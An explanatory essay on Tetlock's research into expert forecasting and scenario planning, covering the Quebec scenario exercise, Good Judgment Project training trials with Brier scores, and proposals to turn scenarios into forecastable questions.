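The Canadian and Japanese exercises were a small part of a study that lasted about two decades. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, report that Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on political and economic trends, and had 82,361 forecasts by 2003. The experts typically said how likely each of three outcomes was, for instance that a government would lose ground at the next election, keep its position or strengthen it.

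Tetlock sorted the experts by how they thought into hedgehogs and foxes, terms he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain nearly everything with one big idea, while foxes draw on many, distrust grand theories and can see the case for outcomes they don't expect. The foxes were more accurate on ordinary questions, and they learned more from their mistakes. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes who were surprised by a result changed their minds about 59% as much as their earlier odds required, and hedgehogs only 19%.

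Consultants sell scenario exercises to companies as a cure for overconfidence. Tetlock tested this on his experts around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence. When he asked only whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. He then split the same possibilities into many detailed futures, which differed in how well the separatists did at elections, how the referendum went, whether the economy slumped and how bitter the dispute became. The experts gave each future a probability. The total should still have been 100%, but it averaged 158%, and 209% among foxes.

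Suppose, for example, that an expert thinks Canada has a 20% chance of breaking up, and someone lists eight ways it could happen. The probabilities of the eight should add up to 20%, an average of 2.5% each. But 2.5% seems too low for a story with a believable election, referendum and recession in it, so the expert says 5%. Eight such answers add up to 40%, double the original estimate, even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

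The estimated probability of the futures in which Canada survives can grow in the same way. Tetlock describes Quebec seceding, the Maritime provinces clinging to Ontario, and Alberta flirting with the United States, in a passage from the book that Bryan Caplan quotes in *Mind Wide Open*. The images are vivid and the plots plausible, he writes, and "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". The forecasters in Istanbul had rated a single event as more likely when it came with a cause. Tetlock's experts did something similar for one future after another, and the increases added up.

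Caplan reports that the foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors. They were willing to take an odd future seriously and knew enough to see how it might come about. A hedgehog who believes that rich democracies never break up can quickly dismiss the idea of Alberta leaving Canada. A fox who knows Canadian politics will think of the province's oil and its quarrels with Ottawa, and the departure starts to look possible. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that on ordinary questions it was hedgehogs who did worse in their own fields than outside them. Expertise seems to have magnified whichever mistake the forecaster was already inclined to make.

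### Dividing by the total

The simplest way to correct probabilities that add up to more than 100% is to divide each one by the total. If an expert's probabilities add up to 158%, a 30% estimate for one future becomes 0.30/1.58, or about 19%. For a fox with a total of 209%, the same estimate becomes about 14%.

Dividing makes the probabilities consistent, but it brings back the original estimates only if every future grew in the same proportion. Futures that the expert had hardly considered before probably grow more. Here is an invented example:

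| | Simple question | Total for the detailed futures | After dividing by 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 75% | 88% | 56% |
| Canada breaks up | 25% | 70% | 44% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The chance of a break-up has risen from 25% to 44%, although the figures in the final column still look plausible. Canada stayed together, so this expert's Brier score would have risen from 0.125 to 0.39.

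Tetlock's foxes had roughly this experience. Collins reports that after they adjusted their probabilities to add up to 100%, their estimates tended to differ from their original ones and were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. Caplan likewise writes that the exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. Most hedgehogs, whom the exercise was supposed to help, had not become more open-minded, and it harmed the foxes, who hadn't needed it.

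The evidence that scenarios made the experts inconsistent is strong, because probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happened to Canada. The evidence about accuracy is weaker, because however many experts took part, they forecast the future of only two countries. Quebec's voters rejected independence in October 1995 by about one percentage point. An expert who had become more worried about a break-up scored worse because it didn't happen, but may have judged the danger better than one who had never thought about it.

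The experts also had little reason to check their sums. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Forecasting tournaments* that the original study was not designed to bring out people's best performance. It had no formal competition, and Tetlock had to promise wary professionals anonymity. Someone competing for a prize might have added up their numbers and noticed the problem.

A writer can use this check only on scenarios that exclude one another, because otherwise their probabilities can correctly add up to more than 100%. Scenario planners usually don't write them that way. Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021), a set of slides on the method, states that scenarios are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. In the British government's set for 2030, for example, AI replaces many office workers in one scenario and downloadable models nearly match the best ones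 in another, but both could happen. The writer would need to define the scenarios so that they don't overlap, and add an option for "none of these", before asking anyone for probabilities.

### Forty-five minutes of training

The later trial was part of a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, sponsored by IARPA, an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Most questions were about events between a month and a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%.

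In the first year, the project randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. People who took probability training learned to start from comparable past cases, average several estimates, and use polls and statistical models where they could. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, list what the scenario course taught:

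1. Give probabilities that are coherent, so that those for all the possible outcomes add up to one.
2. Explore and challenge assumptions.
3. Identify the main causes that could drive events.
4. Consider the best and worst cases, and use them to set a range that should contain the true answer 95% of the time.
5. Avoid correcting too far in the other direction.

One question in the tournament was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. A volunteer might start with a 30% chance that he would leave and a 70% chance that he would stay. Next the volunteer would ask what his staying depended on, perhaps his coalition keeping its majority, and what could change that, such as a rise in Italy's borrowing costs. The volunteer would then imagine a worst case for Berlusconi, in which investors panic and his allies desert him within weeks, and a best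 case, in which the markets calm down and he survives until the next election. After thinking about the panic, the volunteer might raise the chance of his leaving to 45%, but would remember the last step and not jump to 90%. (Berlusconi resigned in November.) The whole exercise takes a few minutes and produces very little narrative.

Chang and colleagues report the results for the first year:

| Training | Forecasters | Mean Brier score | Improvement |
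|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 0.42 | n/a |
| Scenario | 113 | 0.38 | 11% |
| Probability | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |

On a yes-or-no question, a person who always gives the correct answer about a 54% chance scores about 0.42, and one who always gives it about 56% scores about 0.38. That gap is small, but forecasters' scores on these questions were also close together. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with 45 minutes of scenario training would have scored better than a randomly chosen untrained person about 64% of the time.

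This is the best evidence that some kind of work with scenarios can make probabilities more accurate. The volunteers forecast real events on many different subjects, and the researchers assigned them to courses at random and scored their forecasts with a fixed rule. One weakness is that the Good Judgment team evaluated courses it had written. Another is that the untrained group did not spend 45 minutes on something else, so some of the benefit could have come from trained people feeling better prepared and trying harder. In the first year, trained people revised their forecasts slightly more often, making 1.58 forecasts per question compared with 1.35. Chang and colleagues calculated that this explained a small part of the effect.

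They also counted only people who had tried more than 30 questions. If the three groups began at about the same size, this rule excluded more of the trained people, and those who remained may have been unusually keen. That would make the training look better than it was.

### Was probability training better?

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) had already analysed the same year in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* and reached a slightly different conclusion. Scenario training was better than none, but probability training was better still. If the two courses were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

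The two papers disagree mainly because they cover different people. Mellers and colleagues analysed almost 1,600 forecasters, including some who worked in teams and some who worked alone but could see others' predictions. Chang and colleagues analysed 384, apparently only people who worked alone. The larger analysis is probably the better guide, because a modest difference between the courses is much easier to detect in a larger group and because that analysis did not depend on the 30-question limit. Both papers found that scenario training beat no training.

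Mellers and colleagues also scored forecasts according to when people made them, using questions that stayed open for at least a month. These are simple averages of their Brier scores for the three ways of working:

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training helped at the beginning and made almost no difference after that, while probability training helped throughout. Perhaps imagining different futures is most useful before the news makes it obvious which one is more likely. That would be encouraging for people who write about AI years in advance, but the questions stayed open for an average of only 102 days, so even first-week forecasts were short-range.

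Working with other people often mattered more than training. In the last week, untrained people in teams scored 0.22, compared with 0.29 for people with scenario training who worked alone. Team members shared news articles, explained their reasoning and criticised each other's. A scenario writer might do better to argue with a few well-informed people than to write another scenario alone.

### Why the two results may agree

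The people in the two studies did very different things, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Tetlock found in the first study that scenarios made people's probabilities worse, and he later helped to show in the second that scenarios improved them.

The volunteers' course began by teaching them to avoid the experts' mistake. It taught them that the probabilities for a complete set of outcomes must not add up to more than 100%, and it warned them against inventing incoherent scenarios and predicting too much change. The tournament website also prevented the mistake on most questions, which had two possible answers. Volunteers gave a single percentage for yes and the rest went to no, so the total could not reach 158%.

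The volunteers also imagined much less than Tetlock's experts did. They considered only a best case and a worst case, which pull an estimate in opposite directions. Adding the worst case may work like explaining a second plausible winner in the baseball experiment. Tetlock's experts considered a long list of detailed scenarios, and each one gave them another reason to raise a probability. The studies suggest that imagining a couple of contrasting possibilities can improve forecasts if people keep track of the total probability, and that imagining many vivid ones can make forecasts worse.

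That is a reasonable interpretation, but nobody has tested it directly. The studies also differed in the people, the incentives, the questions and how far ahead they looked. The scenario course taught all its steps together, so it might have worked just as well without scenarios, because its benefit may have come entirely from the first and last steps, which any teacher of probability would include.

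Later years of the tournament can't settle this, because nobody took scenario training alone again. Chang and colleagues write that the project combined the two courses into one in the second year, while Mellers and colleagues describe the second-year course as probability training. The new course improved scores by 12%. If the original courses had taught entirely different skills, combining them should have improved scores by about 20% (0.90 × 0.89 ≈ 0.80). The smaller gain suggests that the courses had much in common, but the comparison is rough because the questions had changed and the untrained group now included some people who had taken scenario training the year before.

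In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. By then, the principle closest to scenario writing was "wildcards, accidents, and black swans". Forecasts that cited comparable past cases had much better scores than the rest, averaging 0.17. Those that cited wildcards averaged 0.40, close to the 0.42 average for all forecasts with a box ticked, and those that cited other people's perspectives averaged 0.63. These differences may be due more to the questions than to the principles, because people probably look for comparable cases when a question has some, and worry about accidents when it doesn't. Still, the results match Mellers and colleagues' comparison of the two courses, in which base rates also led to better forecasts than imagination did.

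A better experiment would have four groups. One would write a page-long story for each possible outcome before forecasting, one would only check that its probabilities add up to 100%, one would do both and one would do neither. Detecting an effect half as large as that of the whole scenario course would take roughly 250 people in each group. The Good Judgment Project had enough volunteers for that in its first year.

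### Turning scenarios into questions

In 2020, Scoblic and Tetlock proposed reconciling scenario planning with forecasting by treating them as separate jobs. In their method, planners first write several contrasting futures. For each one, they work out what people would see in the next year or two if the world were heading that way, and turn these signs into questions with a deadline and a definite answer. Forecasters then put probabilities on a cluster of such questions, and policymakers watch which future the answers point to. According to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), the hope was that rare events would surprise leaders less often and that leaders would know which preparations to make first.

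Returning to Quebec, suppose a planner gives a 20% chance to a future in which it leaves Canada within ten years. An early sign would be a separatist victory at the next provincial election. The planner thinks the separatists would win that election in 90% of the futures where Quebec leaves and 40% of those where it stays. The overall chance of a victory is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%.

The planner would learn a good deal about the next ten years from one election. If the separatists win, the chance that Quebec will leave rises to 0.18/0.50, or 36%, and if they lose, it falls to 4%.

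The forecasters' answer can be useful even before the vote. Suppose they give the separatists a 70% chance of winning, when the planner's own estimates imply 50%. The planner could match their forecast by raising the chance that Quebec leaves to 60%. But if the separatists would also win in 60% of the futures where Quebec stays, instead of 40%, the same forecast implies only a 33% chance that it leaves. Even excellent election forecasters may therefore tell the planner very little about independence, because the planner's conclusion depends on how closely the election is linked to it. Only the planner has estimated that link, and no election result will show directly whether the estimate was right.

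Using several questions makes the result less dependent on any one link, but the answers can be related. For example, separatists who win an election are more likely to call a referendum, so a planner who treats the victory and the referendum as independent signs will count much of the same evidence twice and become too confident.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried something similar with technology policy. Its pilot project, Foretell, asked a crowd of forecasters specific questions about the near future to make experts' big-picture scenarios easier to measure. CSET's *Future Indices* explains the underlying problem by quoting Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, who say the precision needed to score a question "precludes asking 'big' questions".

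A pilot like Foretell can show whether people can write such questions and whether a crowd will answer them, but without a comparison group it can't show that combining scenarios with forecasting works better than either alone. The Good Judgment trial had a comparison group, but its volunteers received their questions from the tournament's organisers and used scenarios only to think about the answers.

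The Canadian exercise suggests that it would be safer to get probability estimates from forecasters who have never read the scenarios. If the people who wrote the scenarios also estimate the probabilities, they will do so with every plot fresh in their minds, as Tetlock's foxes did. A researcher could also give the same questions to two randomly chosen groups, let only one read the scenarios first, and score both once the outcomes are known.
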